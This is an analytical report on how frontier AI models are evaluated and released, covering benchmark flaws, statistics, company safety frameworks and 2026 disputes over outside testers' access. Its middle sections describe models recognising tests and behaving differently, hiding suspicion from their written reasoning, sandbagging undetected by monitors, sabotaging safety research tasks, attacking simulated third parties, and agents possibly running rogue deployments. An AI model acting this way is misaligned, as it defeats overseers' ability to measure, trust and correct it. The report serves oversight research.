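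Faults in the test have similar effects. Anthropic found that memory limits on Terminal-Bench were so tight that up to 13% of results were unreliable. Doubling the limits after a failure cut such errors to below 1%. On a simulated airline help desk, the rules banned changes to the cheapest tickets, but Opus 4.5's solution was to upgrade a customer's ticket first and then change it. The grader marked this as a failure because the reference answer was a refusal. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original test. After Anthropic fixed this and other problems, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, so these faults had hidden a gap of about ten points.

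Testers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by trying harder to draw out its abilities. In 2024 UK AISI reported using better prompts, different settings, extra training, software around the model and ways past its safeguards, but said it was still far from being able to claim that it had found the most a determined user could achieve. But if testers adjust their prompts until a model does well on certain tasks, its score on those tasks will overstate its ability. The institute therefore used separate tasks for tuning and for scoring.

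The right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test. A tester comparing two models should give both the same help, but one judging danger should give each model whatever help works best, because an attacker would. Either way, scores at several budgets are more informative than a single score. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, as Claude Mythos Preview's was on the UK institute's simulated company network, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

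### When every model scores high

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. HealthBench Consensus, a test of health advice, is saturated for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI reports scores between 95.1 and 95.6 for five of them, and the oldest, GPT-5.5, scored highest. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work, the same models scored from 51.8 (GPT-5.5) to 64.7 (Astra).

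Few tests are perfect. Once a model answers nearly every good question correctly, more of its remaining failures come from ambiguous questions and inconsistent grading. OpenAI thinks the main HealthBench test is close to this "noise ceiling", even though Astra scores only 58.3 on it. ExploitGym may also have a ceiling well below 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the benchmark's 869 cases, and that some of the rest can't be solved. Without knowing how many are unsolvable, nobody can tell how much room for improvement is left.

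When a model saturates a test for a dangerous capability, the developer can no longer use that test to rule the capability out. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 roughly reached the thresholds that Anthropic had set in advance for its automated AI research tests, which included training a language model and writing a compiler. Scores well below the thresholds would have been good evidence that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, but scores near them left the question largely open. So Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff who used the model heavily, and none thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

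Anthropic expected this to continue. It thought models would soon solve every short, well-defined task that experts can do, but would still fail at work that takes weeks and involves other people. By September 2026 it had stopped running the old tests, many of which had become too easy for its models. It relied instead mainly on its researchers' daily experience, along with CoBench, METR's assessment and its own capabilities index.

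These replacements more directly address the question Anthropic needs to answer, but people outside the company can't repeat most of them. Staff impressions are also harder to compare across models than test scores, and they come from people who work for the company that wants to release the model.

Developers can also dismiss a high score too easily when a test is saturated. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training ran influence campaigns against simulated people, and its score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets weren't human. Both reasons are fair, but Anthropic would presumably have found a low score reassuring. A test is a poor safety check if the developer accepts low scores as reassurance but would never treat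 a high score as cause for alarm.

When a benchmark saturates, the usual response is to use a harder one, but that may soon saturate too. ExploitBench lasted about four months before Astra saturated it, and by November Mowshowitz considered it essentially saturated for Anthropic's models as well.

### Three successes against two

In the UK institute's first reports, Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over many attempts, so this difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better hacker.

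A confidence interval shows how rough. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small numbers, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With ten attempts, the bottom line is 1.384, and the two results become:

| Result | Calculation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
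| 3 of 10 | (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384 | 11% to 60% |
| 2 of 10 | (0.2 + 0.192 ± 0.314) / 1.384 | 6% to 51% |

Most of each interval lies inside the other, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two models differ, so it helps to compare the results directly. The models had five successes between them, split three to two, which is the smallest gap possible with that total. If both had a true success rate of 25%, they would still get different scores about 80% of the time.

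The later results don't settle the matter either. A newer snapshot of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, but two models with the same true success rate of 45% would produce a gap at least that large about 26% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, a tester would need about 290 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A full run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, so 290 runs at that price would cost nearly $25,000 for each model.

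The ranking may not matter much for judging danger. One success proves that a model can take over that network, but repeated failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 28%.

With enough data, even rare events allow a firm comparison. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this wide would appear less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

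But repeating a task only shows how a model does on that task. In its card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports 59.27% on Terminal-Bench, plus or minus 1.34 points, from 1,335 trials. The standard formula gives that margin for 1,335 independent trials, but these were 15 attempts at each of 89 tasks. If the model always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, the extra attempts would add no information, and the margin for tasks of this kind in general would be about 5.2 points. The actual margin is somewhere between these two figures, and only more tasks would narrow it.

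Picking the best of several results also tends to make a score too high. When Anthropic assessed the dangers of Opus 4.5, it used the highest score that any snapshot had achieved on each test. If five snapshots each have a true success rate of 30% and make ten attempts, the highest of their five scores will average 47%. This bias is sensible in a safety assessment because it makes the model look more dangerous, but it would be misleading in a comparison with a model that had only one result.

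### When the model suspects a test

More attempts don't help if a model acts differently because it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research looked for signs of this in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. According to OpenAI, the model stated that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 express suspicion that they are being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

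Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens tests of behaviour more directly than tests of ability. A model that recognises a test can choose not to lie or steal data, but it still can't write an exploit if it lacks the skill.

A model may behave better than usual because it infers that it is being watched, or act recklessly because it infers that the situation isn't real. OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored to contaminated tests, because either kind may fail to measure what the tester intended.

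Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an early example of a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model told its testers it suspected a test, or refused to continue, about 13% of the time, and that it generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious material, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

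That experiment is better evidence than a count of suspicious remarks, because the researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests and observed the effect on its behaviour. The result was partly reassuring, since Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply reminded the model of its principles. However, the same internal activity may have other functions, so suppressing it could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to test recognition.

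Anthropic now looks for awareness that models don't put into words. In audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. This matters more than how often they changed, because noticing tests is a problem only if it changes the model's behavior, and a model that notices just a few is a serious problem if it then behaves completely differently.

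Another remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. OpenAI tried this by replaying staff coding tasks with simulated tools. When another model was shown the original record beside Astra's replay, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time. If the replays were indistinguishable from real work, that figure would be about 50%. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown this awareness, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The awareness visible in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though awareness they didn't express still could.

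Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to whether a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as using only lower-case letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When asked to answer a history question while thinking about something else, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug in its reasoning, then gave the right answer. A model with that much control could leave any suspicion of being tested out of its written reasoning.

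#### Failing on purpose

A model that recognises a test could also fail it deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of ability, it could hide its skill at hacking and appear to need fewer safeguards. In a behaviour test, it could deliberately do a piece of safety research badly while appearing to do its best. OpenAI notes that a model's actions alone may not be enough to distinguish this from an honest mistake.

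OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. This doesn't show that the model sandbags without being told to. Anthropic found no cases of sandbagging in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, but this is less reassuring because it also found that the model was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

Sandbagging can only lower an ability score. A model can't fake breaking into a computer when a program checks whether it got in, so a high score is still good evidence of ability. Low scores are doubtful, especially when a model fails at something it manages in ordinary use or does much worse than its other scores would suggest. Testers can then train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether the missing skill appears. If it does, they still have to work out whether the model was hiding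 the skill or learned it from the training.

### What imperfect scores can still show

These faults matter less when testers look at changes over time. If a clumsy set-up lowers every model's score by ten points, the scores are too low, but the measured rise from one model to the next is still accurate. This is why estimates of how fast models are improving at hacking could broadly agree even though the testers used different tasks.

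A trend in scores can be trusted only if the error stays the same from one model to the next. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a fixed low budget hides part of their improvement. On behaviour tests, models' growing awareness of being tested could make them seem better behaved each year even if they act the same when they think nobody is checking. Trends are therefore more trustworthy for ability than for behaviour.

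Agreement between tests is also valuable, especially when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three tests has a one-in-five chance of wrongly showing a big jump in ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is one in 125. If the same flaw causes all their errors, the chance is still one in five.

The evidence on Astra's hacking ability passes this check fairly well. Memorised answers could have inflated its perfect score on ExploitBench, but they would not explain the new attacks it built in sessions with OpenAI's experts. The experts' help could have improved its results in those sessions, but not on the automated tests. Irregular also found a large improvement on its own tasks. METR's agreement with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1's research ability is weaker evidence, because METR worked mainly from information that Anthropic had given it.

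A score can also be a useful warning before anyone knows exactly what it means. Before it had enough evidence to be sure, OpenAI judged that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber ability. Over several weeks, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Further tests then convinced OpenAI that Astra had reached that level. If the first signs had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost some time, but waiting for certainty would have left a dangerous model with weaker protection.

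UK AISI built its early testing plan around the same idea. It would first run automated tests for a few days to look for anything surprising. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of closer examination by people, and if that also raised concerns, to several weeks of work with outside specialists or trials with human volunteers. The first tests don't need to measure danger precisely, as long as their results change when it rises.

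A false alarm in such a system wastes some experts' time, but a missed danger means the model never gets the full examination. The institute said in 2024 that it didn't yet know how often its quick tests would miss something. It could find out by giving the full examination to a few models that had passed the quick tests.

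## How test results enter the release decision

At the leading developers, people inside the company decide whether a worrying test result changes a release. The developers' safety frameworks describe how results reach them and when outsiders take part. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

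| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | An internal governance function |
| When outsiders take part | In testing, "as appropriate"; in a compulsory review of some risk reports | When OpenAI wants deeper testing and suitable testers are available | "Where required or appropriate" |
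| What a high score leads to | Nothing fixed in advance | A review by an internal advisory group | A closer assessment and a response plan |

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's staff experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

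No score triggers any of these steps. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report in two situations. The first is when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has cut the public version so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, so its next heavily cut report should need a review. The second is when the Trust asks for a review, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete report and can publish their criticism if they leave out confidential details.

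Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised less, separating what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but accepts that the company helped create the impression that it had bound itself to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* prefers this honesty to commitments that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but warns that the new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

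Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic covers those in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet California's law on frontier AI. According to Anthropic, this framework has capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control.

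### Scores that start a discussion

OpenAI comes closer to an automatic rule. It gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can determine whether the model has reached a capability threshold, or ask for more research, which may include tests by outsiders. It then makes a recommendation, but the chief executive can overrule the group or decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

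OpenAI has much less discretion once it has concluded that a model has reached a threshold. At the High level, it must have adequate safeguards before release. At the next level, Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. These rules therefore depend on the company's judgement, which test scores inform but do not determine.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn the company before a model becomes seriously dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company examines it more closely and writes a response plan. The plan usually calls for stronger safeguards, but if the company decides that the model is still far from the danger level, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but a company in a hurry could also respond to an alert by raising the threshold.

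Google DeepMind may also conclude that its own release adds little risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker protection. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the new governance section thin and concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

### How the promises compare

Twelve developers, including Meta and xAI, had published such policies by the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* appeared. Meta ties each risk level to a decision. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta may release a model if the risk is "moderate", won't release it if the risk is "high", and stops development if the risk is "critical". But someone still has to decide whether a model gives "significant" help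 towards a catastrophe or would "uniquely enable" one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

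Independent oversight was especially weak. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that they broke a promise. These grades measure what the companies had written down by 2025, so they don't reflect the later versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, or how well any company keeps its commitments.

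### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks.

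Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. Under the Code, qualified independent evaluators should also test the most capable models unless, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

These rules make it harder to skip outside testing or keep quiet about it, but they don't let outside testers block a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both sets of rules, treats outside evaluations as additional evidence for a "holistic judgment". If OpenAI judges the remaining risk too high, it must reduce that risk before deploying the model.

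Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise little. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal frameworks separate from their more ambitious safety policies, so breaking a promise in those policies may not lead to a fine.

### Three releases

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early in training that this model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, starting on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's own tests then showed that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale.

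Outside groups, including government bodies, had tested Mythos Preview for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. Anthropic reports that it used their results in its overall risk assessment, but it cites its own findings to explain its decision to hold the model back. AISI's results support that decision, since Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the institute's simulated company network.

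The safety policy didn't require the decision either, according to a footnote in the system card, so Anthropic made its most restrictive release decision of the year voluntarily. Anthropic judged under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low, partly because hacking wasn't among its thresholds.

#### Claude Fable 5

In June, Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5, to the public and relied on classifiers to address a danger it had already found in Mythos Preview.

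According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, outside testers at AISI found that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. Classifiers that screen users' requests are a poor defence against this. Anthropic published the result in the system card and released Fable 5 anyway. Simula objects that Anthropic put this and other steps backwards under a reassuring headline, but it also found similar problems in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

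After the release, the US government forced both models offline with an emergency export-control order. Simula attributes the order to national security concerns and does not mention a test result.

#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from an internal evaluation that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced that it would also work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

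OpenAI slowed its work because of early evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company paused some training, moved work into more secure systems and expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 18 August many tasks were still on hold. Other work on Astra continued under stricter controls. The framework allows such work to continue once OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards.

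On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, citing expert-led attacks and automated tests, including the outside benchmark ExploitBench. Two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes these safeguards, including the new monitor for unauthorised actions.

External testers added to this picture but didn't change the decision. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, which was in line with OpenAI's view. AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked simulated third parties when its instructions didn't rule this out. The new monitor guards against that kind of behaviour, but OpenAI modelled it on a system it was already using internally, so AISI's result probably wasn't the reason OpenAI added it.

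### An argument for outside testing

The case for outside testing as a check on developers rests on four assumptions: the results arrive before the release, they concern the model being released, someone compares them with a stated threshold, and the developer has to act if the model has crossed it. If all four held, outside results would constrain releases even when a developer disagreed with them.

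#### Timing

Some outside results arrive before a release. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days. But the developer may have made its decision by then. OpenAI had already restricted Astra when it announced outside tests of the model's abilities.

Anthropic's formal outside reviews come later still, so for now they are more likely to affect the next release than the one they describe. Reviewers receive a risk report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Risk reports come out every three to six months, regardless of the release schedule. METR published its review of the August report in November, when Anthropic had released several newer models, including Fable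 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

A developer's own evidence can also arrive late. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

#### The version tested

External evaluators often test a version of the model that differs slightly from the released one. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. The difference matters little for capability tests if the two versions are close, but it matters more for safeguard tests, because fixing a weakness makes the test result out of date. This happened with GPT-5.5, and AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards.

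Google DeepMind repeats its main assessment if a later version has new abilities that could undermine the earlier conclusion. OpenAI does much the same for updates that are more capable than expected. Neither company promises to bring back the outside testers when it does so.

#### The threshold

Most thresholds are written as descriptions, and it is hard to tell whether an outside test result meets one. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". If a model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, that result is relevant, but nobody has established what success rate would correspond to Critical. METR stated that it wasn't checking whether Mythos 5.1 met any of Anthropic's thresholds.

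A developer can also reinterpret or rewrite a threshold. The CB-2 threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team. In April Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of those words. It argued that the threshold was meant for a much bigger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did seven weeks later. Anthropic was open about this, and its reading may well be the more sensible one, but an outside tester who had shown that Mythos Preview met the threshold as written would not have changed the outcome.

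Anthropic's threshold for automated research is its most precise, but it still led to a dispute. Under Anthropic's detailed definition, the total pace of progress must double, and automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. This weakens the defence that only the acceleration caused by AI counts.

#### The duty to act

Developers promise to respond to their own conclusions about risk, but not to an outsider's. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports can recommend ways to reduce risk, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following their recommendations. Another outside review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. OpenAI's advisers may hear from independent experts, but they treat what they hear as one part of the evidence.

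This premise fails more clearly than the other three. Earlier access and more precise thresholds would improve the evidence, but a developer that disagreed with it could still release the model.

### Confirmation or repair

In explaining these three release decisions, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says that an outside test result stopped or delayed a release. Astra comes closest to a delay, but OpenAI attributed it to its own tests and to the break-in at Hugging Face. This is limited evidence, because a company that postponed a launch after a warning might never announce it, and its agreement with the tester might prevent the tester from disclosing it.

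Outside testing may mostly confirm decisions that developers have already made. Mythos Preview and Astra both fit this pattern. In both cases, the developer had the model first, could test it without safeguards, and saw the danger before anyone else. Confirmation still has some value, because a company that calls its own model too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. AISI's results gave other people a reason to take Anthropic's decision seriously.

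The other reading is that outside tests lead developers to fix problems before launch without changing the release date. Outside jailbreakers can find attacks that the developer has missed. OpenAI strengthened GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's attack, and it changed the confirmation rules for its always-on agents after tests that involved outsiders. Developers may also be more careful because they expect an outside test, though that would be hard to detect.

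The evidence supports the first reading for the release decision and the second for the model's safeguards. Test results do lead developers to make repairs, but more likely when the repairs take little work. Fixing a jailbreak may take only a better classifier, whereas fixing a model's tendency to attack strangers when it gets stuck may take weeks of further training.

The best test of whether outside results can delay a release is a case where an outside evaluator saw more danger than the developer did. In one of at least two such cases, AISI's simulation showed more worrying behaviour from Astra than OpenAI's own tests did. OpenAI published the finding in the system card and released the model.

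The other is the dispute over automated research. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR argued that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic accepted only after the launch that it had met the threshold. METR's review may have influenced this change, but Anthropic gave other reasons.

Agreeing with METR a week earlier probably wouldn't have delayed the launch either. For a model past this threshold, Anthropic commits to security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and a risk report with outside review. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. But it promises to delay its own models until they meet that standard only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

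## What access outside testers get, and who controls it

An outside tester that can't delay a release can still find problems, but only within the access the developer gives it. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested the model's predecessors, had no access before release. Developers decide most of these arrangements, but the US government began to decide some of them in 2026.

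### Five kinds of access

| What the tester gets | What it can conclude | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ordinary interface | How the product behaves and how well its safeguards hold | What the model could do without safeguards |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model noticed a limit before crossing it, or suspected a test | Anything the model leaves out of its reasoning |
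| A helpful-only model | Roughly what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed | How likely the safeguards are to fail |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its published conclusion | Whether the documents are complete |
| Staff and premises | How the company runs and watches its models in practice | Whatever lies outside the agreed scope |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside testing still goes through an interface. Testers send prompts and read replies, much as customers would, but often use an earlier version of the model.

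Visible reasoning adds a good deal to tests of behaviour. AISI could have counted GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks without it, but only the reasoning showed that the model had considered whether the attacks were allowed. For tests of dangerous skills, access to a helpful-only model matters more than visible reasoning, because refusals hide less of what that model can do. Judging the danger to the public requires testing both the helpful-only model, to measure the skill, and the version meant for release, to see how hard it is for users to get at that skill.

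Outside testers who get a developer's internal documents can check its argument as well as its model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. The critique lets a reviewer see which doubts the company's staff raised and whether the report addressed them.

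More access also means more ways for secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who stole a remote tester's credentials might be able to copy the model, remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor, especially if the tester could retrain the model or see its internal workings. This is one reason they give for bringing testers on site, where the company can supply the computers and control what leaves the room.

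### Time, secrecy and money

Outside testers often have only a few days, as Apollo Research did with Astra and Irregular usually does. This makes a clean result less convincing, because the tester may have run out of time before finding a problem, though any problem they do find is still real. They also can't observe how a model handles a month-long project.

Outside testing can happen independently of a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

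According to METR, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. So METR could publish a conclusion a company disliked, but the company could weaken it by blocking disclosure of the non-public evidence behind it.

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. METR avoids this problem by taking no fees, though it says that free tokens from the companies support its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Its dependence on access may create more pressure, since it can't test the next model unless the developer provides it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the big developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

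There is little sign that this has silenced METR. In May it publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report, and Anthropic still gave it access to Mythos 5.1 before the September release. This example involves only one company and one critic, though, and a confidentiality agreement might stop another tester from explaining why it had lost access.

### Washington's agreements with developers

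In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to Wccftech. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that these new agreements also cover assessment after release. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI can neither demand a model nor block its release.

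On 2 June, President Trump ordered officials to design a broader voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, this access would come before public release, but according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners". If MeriTalk is right, the order already put the US government ahead of any foreign tester.

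The leading companies accepted the scheme at a White House meeting on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration doesn't plan to publish it, so the public doesn't know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or who the trusted partners are.

Meanwhile, the White House pushed out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor resigned within months, and by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reports. The government may have learned a lot from the models it received, but the public could no longer see its findings. CAISI's budget was about an eighth of AISI's.

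### The access disputes of 2026

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the UK government confirmed in an open letter to business leaders. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had "both Mythos and Fable before they were released", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By then Anthropic had switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the dates. On 12 June the Trump administration barred all foreign nationals, including employees of American companies, from using the two models. Anthropic suspended access for all users on 13 June. On 26 June it said that the government would let it release Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 was available worldwide on 1 July.

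The ban covered far more people than safety testers. But Chatham House, a London think tank, argued that denying foreign safety institutes access to such models weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access days later.

#### Mythos 5.1

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

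AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic's launch announcement also limited the model to a set of US organisations. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. That suggests the government had a say in the decision, but Anthropic didn't publicly explain it.

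AISI still had some access. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. AISI could presumably also have tested Fable 5.1 as a customer once it was on sale, though the stricter safeguards would have made that a poor way to measure its hacking skill.

#### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's account of the report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said it was meant to make US systems secure before partners received the models. The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI's earlier access to Astra must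 have followed a US review or been an exception.

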